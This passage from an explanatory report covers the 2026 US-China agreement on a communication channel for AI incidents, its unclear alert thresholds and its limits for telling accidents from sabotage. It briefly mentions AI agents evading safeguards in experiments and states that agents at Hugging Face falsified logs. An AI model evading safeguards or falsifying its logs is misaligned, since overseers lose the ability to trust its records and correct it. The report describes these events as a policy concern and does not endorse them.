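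The experts the Federation of American Scientists convened in 2025 also expected AI agents to create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. At the time, they had seen agents evade safeguards only in controlled experiments. The intrusions of 2026 have made their concern more concrete, though neither is known to have led to a military response or a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

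### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a way to deal with such cases. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the visit, reports that they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's State Council confirmed the channel and the dialogue the next day.

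"SI" stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to use the term. China still used "AI" in its statement. The difference could cause confusion, because sabotage-based deterrence depends on telling a bid for superintelligence apart from ordinary AI development, and the American name covers both.

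In mid-November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

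Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

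Sisson's distinction matters most for sabotage. The channel suits accidents because a government whose company has lost control of an agent wants its rival to know. But a government that has sabotaged a training run wants to hide it, and would say the same things over the channel as an innocent one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quoted, similarly wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either side could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

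Evidence would help more than assurances because a saboteur would find it harder to fake. A government could hand over the agent's logs, name the company that ran it and show that the agent had been shut down. However, the agents at Hugging Face did falsify logs. Sharing such records could also reveal a company's secrets, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Using the channel for small accidents in calm years could build a record that made later denials more believable.

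Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how that would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding could stop a machine from ordering a strike after a misread intrusion, but a frightened leader could still order one. Bessent did not mention the incident channel in the remarks AsiaOne reported, and it is unclear whether the channel has opened.

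Military communication has improved a little. Defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. The article adds that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Beijing could cut off the AI channel in the same way during another Taiwan crisis.
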